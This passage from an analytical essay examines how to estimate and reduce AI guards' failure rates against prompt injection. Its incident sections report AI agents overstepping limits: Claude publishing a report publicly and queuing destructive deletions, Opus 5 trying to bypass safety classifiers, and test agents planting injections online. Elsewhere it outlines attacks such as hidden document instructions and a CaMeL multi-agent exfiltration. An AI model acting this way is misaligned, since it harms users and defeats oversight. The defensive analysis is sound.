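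Liu and colleagues' method lets testers reuse old samples if the definition of a failure changes. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, might decide after a test that revealing a supplier's balance is also a failure. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story until the true rate rose from 4 to 29 in 100,000, then reused the old samples. Versions of their method guided by activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The two competing methods had concentrated on the original kind of failure, and their estimates were about 60% too low.

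### Scoring the estimates

Researchers need a scoring rule to compare these methods, and their choice of rule can change which method wins. Ordinary squared error hardly works for small rates, since an estimate of zero for a rate of one in a million has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used a penalty based on r, the true rate divided by the estimate:

penalty = r − ln r − 1

This rule punishes underestimates much more than overestimates.

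| Size of the error | Penalty if the estimate is too low | Penalty if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 94 | 3.6 |

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a more general rule with an adjustable weighting of underestimates against overestimates. When the two counted about equally, their splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombined activations did better than splitting because recombining produced mostly overestimates.

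For example, the vendor with 365,000 attacks a year can tolerate 2.7 failures per million. Suppose its guard's true rate is 5 in a million. A method that always triples the true rate gives an estimate of 15 in a million, and the vendor correctly rejects the guard. A method that is right on average but often misses by a factor of ten may give 0.5 in a million, and the vendor would then deploy the guard and have nearly two incidents a year. But if the true rate is 1 in a million, the method that triples it gives 3 in a million, and the vendor rejects a good guard. A vendor protecting private files may prefer to take that risk, while one protecting small refunds may not.

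A method that tends to overestimate is a poor substitute for a deliberate safety margin, because the size of the bias can vary. Parulekar and Liu found that recombining activations overestimated probabilities most for the rarest events. An operator would do better to use the most accurate estimate available and add a margin to it.

The most dangerous underestimate is exactly zero, because it implies no incidents over any number of attacks, even though it usually means only that the search found no failures. Wu and Hilton's penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring the results they applied an adjustment that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives zero a large but finite penalty, so it can score the unadjusted results. This change matters most for the two importance-sampling methods that performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, because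 they often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

When ordinary sampling finds no failures, a tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. After 65,536 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 46 in a million. That bound doesn't apply when importance sampling finds no failures, because the runs came from a different distribution. In Liu and colleagues' test with requests about illegal goods, one competing method estimated the rate as zero in all five repetitions of 1,024 samples, although the true rate was about 0.25%. Ordinary sampling would have found about 13 failures in the same number of runs.

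### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risk grows with the number of queries. Even when a query seems to fail, each attempt often has a small chance of working, so someone who repeats it enough may succeed. They measure this chance for each query in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the chance for the worst query in a much larger set.

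The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, the theory implies that the tail approximately follows

−ln Q(n) ≈ C ÷ nᵇ

Jones and colleagues estimate C and b from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then calculate Q for larger n. In an invented example, a tester tests the bookkeeper's assistant on 1,000 hostile invoices, measures the first two rows of this table, and calculates the rest with the formula.

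| Invoices as risky as this | Chance that the invoice works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | forecast |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 invoices once, probably none would have worked. But among a million similar invoices, the most effective one would work about once in 15 tries.

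Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions. The researchers mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model without sampling answers.

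The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. Other forecasts estimated the chance that at least one query would succeed among as many as 500,000. When these started from 1,000 queries, their average error was a factor of about 20.

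A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These experiments extended the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that it could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and small errors in the riskiest measurements become large errors in the forecast. In the invented example, if the second measurement had been one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of a million invoices would drop from 6.5% to 2.6%.

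### An attacker who chooses the input

None of these studies estimated the failure rate of a guard against prompt injection. The conditions each study held fixed matter when applying its methods to such a guard, because an attacker may be able to change them.

| Study | Held fixed | Largest model | Rarest events with a known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Rule for generating inputs | Four layers | 1 in a billion |
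| Parulekar and Liu | Rule for generating inputs | Four layers | 1 in a billion |
| Dorman and colleagues | One prompt | 8 million parameters | Not known in the extreme tail |
| Yang and colleagues | One prompt | 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion |
| Liu and colleagues | One prompt | 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Jones and colleagues | Rule for generating queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Worst of 90,000 queries |

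An estimate for one prompt gives the guard's failure rate against an attacker who sends the same hostile invoice repeatedly. But the rate differs between invoices, and the attacker will look for one with a high rate.

A failure rate estimated for a rule that generates inputs is an average over those inputs, so it can be correct and still barely reflect the one input an attacker would choose.

Wu and Hilton suggest getting around this by using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive. If the total failure rate were lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input could make the model fail every time. This is very hard to show because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens. If they are all equally likely, a failure rate of one in a billion could still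 mean that 10⁸⁵ inputs make the model fail every time.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues come closest to describing an attacker. Their queries come from an automated attacker that writes many variations without learning from the replies, so the forecasts estimate how far persistence alone would get. They don't cover an attacker who revises each attempt, like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment. Jones and colleagues leave such changes in the query distribution to future work.

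Adaptive testing and importance sampling can use the same search. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding attacks can also be used for importance sampling, as long as the tester can calculate how likely each attack is under both the original distribution and the search. A developer could then use the successful attacks to repair the guard, and use the importance weights to estimate how often the guard would fail on the original distribution.

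### Checking an estimate of one in a million

The most convincing check is to run the 100 million ordinary trials anyway, which is feasible for small models. In Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, a one-in-a-million event occurs about 4,300 times, enough to measure its rate to within 1.5%. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of that reference value at 48%.

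A much smaller test can catch a dangerous underestimate. If 300,000 ordinary runs produce no failures, the rule for clean runs gives 95% confidence that an estimate of one in a million isn't ten times too low. At eight cents a run, the test would cost $24,000. It couldn't reveal an overestimate, but an overestimate is less likely to cause an incident.

If the harm is a specific text, the tester can read its probability from the model. Yang and colleagues obtained their reference values this way. They ran the model normally and recorded the probability it gave the target token at each step, whether or not it sampled that token. The sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance equals, on average, the true probability that the token appears, and even runs without the token contribute to the estimate. For the rarest events, the relative error was about 1%.

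For the bookkeeper's assistant, the text could be the attacker's account number. Whenever the assistant begins a payment request, the tester would calculate the probability that it fills in that number. The tester would need the model's token probabilities, which customers of a commercial model may not have. The calculation also covers only the model, so the tester would have to account separately for any classifier that inspects the payment.

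A tester who can't specify the harmful text in advance can test the estimation method on more common failures. For example, they could loosen a classifier's threshold until it misses one attack in 1,000, measure that rate by ordinary sampling and compare it with the method's estimate. Wu and Hilton did something similar, tuning their searches on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 before moving to rarer ones. Close agreement is encouraging, but the guard may fail in different ways at the stricter threshold.

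Repeating the estimate with new random numbers is a weaker check. For the assistant with two ways to fail, nearly every repetition would give the same estimate, a tenth of the true rate.

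## What deployed systems reveal

Data from real use could in principle provide the failure rate that tests can't. A popular agent handles more tasks in a day than a tester could write in a lifetime, and it faces real attacks, so nobody has to guess what attackers will send. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because it counts both crashes and miles. Companies that deploy guards usually have an incomplete count of failures, and they rarely publish a count of attacks.

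### Flagged Claude Code sessions

Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions from real work and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and both percentages count sessions that scored at least 7. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

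The rate in all traffic also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag:

harmful sessions found ÷ all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

If the systems flag 1% of sessions in each mode, they find serious harm in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. If they flag 3% of auto mode sessions and still 1% of manual ones, the auto mode figure rises to 72. Auto mode looks worse once its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if blocked commands also trigger flags, because auto mode would then have many more flagged sessions in which the guard had prevented the harm. Anthropic gives neither the share of sessions flagged nor the number it examined.

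Users also chose their own mode. A developer working on a production database may prefer to approve commands by hand, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. Manual approval was also often partly automatic. By June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run almost any command without asking. The study therefore compares auto mode with manual approval as people actually use it, which is fair for most users but not for those who review commands carefully.

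The analysis doesn't separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes, so the 2.4% isn't a failure rate against prompt injection.

### Fifty-two dangerous actions

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports the action classifier's miss rate on real cases. The company collected 52 actions in which Claude, while trying to help an employee, had gone beyond what the employee authorised. The classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine.

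If the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 28%. But Anthropic could include only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that both missed. Those are probably the actions whose danger is hardest to see, so the true miss rate may be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

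The same post reports false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one blocks, reduced that to 0.4%. In exchange for far fewer interruptions, Anthropic accepted that the second stage also raised the miss rate on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

An operator can't estimate the number of incidents from the 17%, because the post doesn't report how often an agent attempts a dangerous action. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the figure describes an older version.

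Anthropic has also described dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the guard stops some dangerous actions on real tasks, but not how many similar actions it allowed.

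When monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the individual outputs a model produces. An agent may need a hundred completions for one task, so a rate just under 0.01% could affect almost 1% of tasks. The figure covers only the attempts that monitoring caught, includes some test traffic, and does not measure attacks by outsiders.

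### Bug bounties

Companies can also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find attacks. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a one-week bounty that Anthropic held with Gray Swan. Experts attacked models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they faced.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
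| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |
| Least robust model in the bounty | 14.29% |

The organisers call this bounty live because people competed for prizes by attacking current models. The attacks took place in staged scenarios, not on customers' agents. As in Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

The bounty's rules also affect the percentages. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, but could fail any number of times. Someone who failed 499 times and then found an attack that works every time would add one success in 500 attempts, or 0.2%. A criminal with the same attack could keep using it. The 0.19% therefore better measures how much effort a first success took than how likely a good attack is to work.

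Such results are also less useful if they arrive after a model's release. When Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 in July, it was still setting up the model's bounty, so customers could use the model before this evidence was available.

Bug bounty payouts are a poor measure of how many flaws a deployed system has. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile website could get Anthropic's Claude chatbot to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself, so it paid no bounty, and it then closed the flaw. A count of paid reports would therefore miss this flaw, and public reports include it only because an outsider also found it.

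### Demonstrated flaws and real attacks

Paul's leak was a demonstration, as were many of the best-known cases. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant pass internal company data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

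A year later, Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Copilot alter whatever the user was drafting and copy the same instructions into it. The new document could then infect other documents. Willison writes that Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but that no available protection covered the whole class of attack.

In a real attack in February 2026, someone used stolen publishing credentials to release an unauthorised update to Cline, a coding agent. The update installed a second AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. According to Adnan Khan, a researcher who had reported the weakness to Cline, the attacker got the credentials by injecting instructions into an AI assistant that sorted the project's bug reports.

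A demonstrated flaw shows that a guard can fail, as does a success in an adaptive test. The Cline attack also shows that someone had a motive to exploit such a failure. But neither gives a failure rate. The 4,000 downloads measure the damage from one success, and the number of people who had tried to hijack Cline's assistant, or similar assistants in other projects, is unknown. Even a count of victims would be a bad guide to the number of guard failures, because one injection can harm thousands of people who never ran the hijacked agent.

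### Counting attempts in the wild

Public counts of attacks on ordinary users' agents seem to be scarce. Fernando Irarrázaval could count 6,000 emails because he had invited people to send them to a single mailbox. A researcher who searched the web for hidden instructions could count the pages that contain them, but not the agents that read those pages. A guard can fail only when an agent reads one of them.

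In one recent case the investigators knew both the number of incidents and the number of test runs, because the attacker was their own software. Willison describes an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, whose agents had internet access during hacking tests in July 2026. In 19 of 122 runs (16%), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, partly by posting a fake bug report that contained a prompt injection aimed at other people's coding agents. The institute knows of no real-world harm. The 16% figure is the rate at which its agents misbehaved with some safety filters off, and doesn't measure how often anyone else's guard would have stopped them.

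Vendors are in a better position to count attacks. Anthropic's probes already scan incoming content, so the company could publish the number of suspected attacks, though false alarms could inflate it. Suppose a vendor's probe scans a million items, of which 100 are hostile, and catches 95 of those. If its false-alarm rate were 0.4%, like that of Anthropic's action classifier, it would also flag about 4,000 harmless items. The number of alarms would then be about 40 times the number of attacks, and it would leave out the five hostile items that the probe missed, which are the most likely to have done harm.

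Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. If an agent pays the wrong account, the supplier will eventually complain, but someone whose private files leaked may never find out. Crosley cites a 2026 survey of 250 security and IT leaders by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. In it, 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered a breach, and 53% admitted to withholding reports of AI breaches. HiddenLayer has an interest in alarming figures, and the survey covers AI breaches of every kind. Just over one in eight of those reported involved autonomous agents. Still, if even a fraction of that many organisations withhold reports, public incident lists are badly incomplete.

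Many countries require companies to report certain leaks of personal data, but a misdirected payment or a deleted folder may not qualify. These laws also generally don't require a company to report the attacks that its guard stopped, so an outsider who read every public notice would learn of some of the failures and almost none of the successes.

### Ten incidents, six failure rates

The missing numbers can change an estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the large vendor whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day learns of ten successful prompt injections in a year. Its guard's failure rate is

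failure rate per attack = known incidents ÷ (attacks × share of successes discovered)

The vendor knows it handled 3.65 billion tasks, but not how many contained an attack or how many successful attacks it failed to notice.

| Tasks that contain an attack | Attacks in the year | Failure rate if the vendor discovers every success | Failure rate if it discovers one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3,650 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
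| 1 in 10,000 | 365,000 | 27 in a million | 270 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 36.5 million | 0.27 in a million | 2.7 in a million |

All six rates are consistent with the same ten incidents, although the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. Only one meets a target of one in a million.

The vendor can make some decisions without the table. If it can tolerate one incident a year, ten known incidents are too many whichever row is correct, and it should change something. The failure rate per attack matters more to a buyer whose traffic is different. If the bookkeeper's firm used the same guard against its ten hostile invoices a year, it could expect a bad payment about once every four years at the highest rate and once every 365,000 years at the lowest.

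A vendor could narrow the range by having people review a random sample of tasks. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, a sample of 100,000 would include about ten, enough to tell the three rows apart. The reviewers would have to recognise attacks that the guard had missed, and they would need permission to read private traffic.

The uncertainty is worse when there are no known incidents. A year without incidents is good evidence that a guard works if it stopped 365,000 attacks in that time, but it is no evidence if nobody attacked it.

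### Normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who broke auto mode in August 2026, had warned eight months earlier that companies would misread a clean record. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his security blog Embrace The Red, takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for how organisations come to accept departures from their own rules as normal. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had data showing that parts eroded in cold weather, but managers explained the problem away because earlier flights had come back safely.

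Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let agents act on a model's output. The first shortcut works, so it becomes the new baseline, and people stop reviewing the output because nothing went wrong last time. Companies also gain a competitive advantage by moving fast. Eventually, he writes, organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He thinks it is especially dangerous when vendors make insecure settings the default for all their users.

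Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. By the rule for clean runs, the 24 earlier successes showed only that the chance of disaster was below 12% per flight, with 95% confidence. Managers who felt reassured by that record had no statistical grounds for believing in a much smaller risk, and the erosion was a reason to believe in a larger one.

Claude Code's users show some signs of the drift Rehberger describes. They approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first wrote about auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. The share of users with a standing rule that lets some commands run unprompted was growing by about one percentage point a week. Better models may justify part of that trust, since Sonnet 5 let through far fewer attacks than Sonnet 4.6 in the bounty. But users who stop reading the prompts can't tell whether the agent has become safer or they have been lucky.

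Anthropic's decisions are harder to classify. Its first post on auto mode called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and said the feature shouldn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its other apps. Rehberger might see this as a temporary shortcut becoming a baseline. In between, however, the company commissioned outside attacks on the classifier, repaired some of the weaknesses they exposed and published the remaining miss rate, which NASA's managers didn't do with the eroding parts.

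The main objection to Rehberger's argument is that safe operation is evidence. Every attack that a guard stops makes a high failure rate less likely, as in the Bayesian calculations for aircraft software, and ignoring years of such results would also be a mistake. If the large vendor could show that its guard had stopped all 365,000 attacks in a year, the upper bound on its failure rate for attacks like those would be about eight in a million, which few laboratory tests come close to establishing.

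This objection holds only if the vendor has counted the attacks, would have noticed a successful one and has kept the guard unchanged. A vendor that replaces its model every month collects about 30,000 attacks on each version, which can only bound the failure rate at roughly 100 in a million. The firm with ten hostile invoices a year would need about 30 years without a failure to show that its guard fails less than 1% of the time.

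A deployed system's record also predicts future failures only if future attackers resemble past ones, and attackers may improve quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. Without probes, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while the newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. With probes, the rates were 0.39% and 18.21%. Both versions had practised on the test scenarios, so these rates don't predict losses, but they show that a year of resisting the weaker attacker would reveal little about how a system would initially fare against the stronger one.

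Willison (2025) worries that nobody will care about the problem until a headline case causes serious economic harm. He predicted that coding agents would have a security disaster on the scale of Challenger in 2026, and wrote in August that he very much hoped to be wrong. If the year ends without one, that will be some evidence against his forecast, but it would be much stronger evidence if vendors also published how many attacks their guards had faced.

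## Combining guards and limiting what an agent can do

It is hard to show that a single guard fails only once in a million attacks, so a developer might combine several weaker guards to try to reach that rate. Alternatively, a deterministic rule can make the harmful action impossible, or limit the damage enough that a weaker guard is acceptable.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has an input classifier, a model with trained resistance and an action classifier, and each misses 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attack is

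0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

About 300 attacks without a failure show that one guard misses less than 1%. If three such guards fail independently, 900 attacks in total would support a combined miss rate below one in a million, which takes 3 million attacks to verify directly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough, but that several redundant ones can dramatically reduce the probability of failure.

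The multiplication is valid only if the guards fail independently. Nuclear engineers worry about common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several protections at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, which disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Similarly, an invoice that reads exactly like a genuine one could get past all three of the bookkeeper's guards.

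If a tenth of each guard's misses share a cause, that cause defeats all three guards in 0.1% of attacks. The other misses coincide less than once in a million attacks, so the combined failure rate is

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ one in 1,000

This is a thousand times the rate that multiplication predicts, and adding a fourth guard with the same weakness would barely lower it. Four such guards could reach one in a million only if no more than about one miss in 10,000 had a shared cause.

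Guards can also fail together because some attacks are harder to stop. Suppose 5% of attacks are hard, and each of three guards misses 20% of the hard attacks and none of the rest. Each guard then misses 1% of all attacks. Even if the guards fail independently on each hard attack, all three miss 0.05 × 0.2³, or 0.04%, of all attacks, which is 400 times the 0.0001% you get by multiplying their individual miss rates.

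### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs, like the voting programs that Butler and Finelli discussed, fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program once it had passed 200 random test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

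Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused them. Several students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment.

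In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-case screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 predicted if failures were independent. Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 cases, while the average group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one.

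*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a vote among five models' programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If guards behave the same way, upgrading all of them would lower each one's miss rate, but multiplying those rates would give a less accurate estimate of the combined miss rate.

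### Shared misses among guards for agents

Any guard can block an action on its own, so the guards' combined failure rate depends partly on how often they fail on the same action. Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for five guards that inspect an agent's proposed actions. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. Yang tested all five on the same 560 actions that a guard ought to block.

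| Guards | Miss rate of each alone | Product | Measured miss rate together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The same two and a third | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Pattern rules and one LLM judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In these figures, an action counts as caught if the guard refers it to a person. The second judge halved the number of misses, but the third caught only three of the 29 dangerous actions that got past the first two. Although all three judges came from one vendor, Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different vendors.

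The pattern rules and a judge both missed the same action about as often as they would if their misses were independent, probably because they work so differently. But only seven actions got past both, so the joint miss rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and Yang's formal tests couldn't establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud software, which they weren't designed to cover. None of the actions came from an adaptive attacker, who could learn the patterns and write an action that matches none of them.

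A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other guards. When Yang added rules for cloud software, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

### Evidence needed for a product of rates

For two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that see the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint rate:

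joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. If each guard misses 1% of attacks and ρ is zero, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. At ρ = 0.01 that rate doubles, and at ρ = 0.1 it is eleven times as high. A developer who wants to multiply the guards' failure rates therefore has to rule out correlations that most tests are too small to detect.

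Measuring ρ requires running both guards on every attack. A working application usually stops at the first block, so its logs don't record whether a later guard would have caught the same attack. Testers often attack each guard separately, with attacks tuned to that guard, but they can't measure ρ this way either. One invoice may get past the input classifier and another past the action classifier, though neither gets past both. Knowing ρ also doesn't tell testers how well an attacker would do against the complete application, because the attacker can search for a single invoice that gets past every guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat success against the complete application as a separate quantity, which testers can measure only by attacking the assembled system.

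The tests applied all three measurements to seven safeguards against jailbreaks, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimate from individual guards was lower than the assembled system's real failure rate. The results also depended heavily on the attack. The best guard cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another.

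Combining guards also increases false alarms. Three guards that each independently stop 1% of honest invoices would together stop about 300 of the firm's 10,000 a year. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted by combining the safeguards' individual rates.

Multiplying the guards' miss rates doesn't reduce the testing needed. If one attack in 10,000 beats the first two guards, the third must miss no more than 1% of those attacks for the system to reach one in a million. To show this, the third guard must stop about 300 such attacks without a miss. Collecting those 300 takes 3 million attacks, as many as it takes to test the whole system as a single guard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also reject subjective arguments for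 independence as too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A deterministic rule can avoid the statistical problem for the actions it covers, and can exclude a whole class of harm, but only if it lists what an agent may do and refuses everything else. Yang's pattern rules were deterministic but still missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, because they listed what was forbidden and allowed the rest.

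CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this idea to an agent's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans actions from the user's request without ever seeing outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't use any tools.

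In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program. For the bookkeeper, it might look like this:

```
for invoice in search_mailbox("invoices from this week"):
    account, amount = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
    pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It records where each value came from, which for the account number is an email. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a policy. The firm's policy could allow payments to registered suppliers and hold any other payment until the bookkeeper approves it.

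Tracking the source of each value fixes a weakness in Willison's original proposal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a new action, but can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted file and can stop the email.

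If the interpreter works correctly, no text in an invoice can make the assistant take a step that isn't in the program or that the policy forbids. The text can still make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, and the assistant will then overpay a registered supplier if the policy doesn't check amounts. The text can also put false statements into a summary. If the policy is wrong, CaMeL will still enforce it. Willison calls the design the first credible mitigation that doesn't just add more AI, but he worries about this last point because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

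### CaMeL's results and their cost

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. These results may understate what CaMeL can do, because they come from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code to the benchmark.

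As a statistical sample, 629 attacks without a success would only put the failure rate below about 0.5%. CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence, because the planning model never reads the attack. An assessor can inspect the interpreter and the policy, just as they can inspect the short program that enforces the supplier register, without estimating how a model will react to every possible wording.

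The guarantee depends on the design's assumptions, and in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a common arrangement that breaks them. They gave a coordinating agent two helpers, one that reads a database and one that sends messages, and each of the three ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent took the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

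Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task, making 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the fix. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer.

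A second benchmark tested agents on multi-step professional tasks. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete program before seeing any of the data.

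Agents that operate a graphical screen are harder to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote a program with a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie pop-up. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

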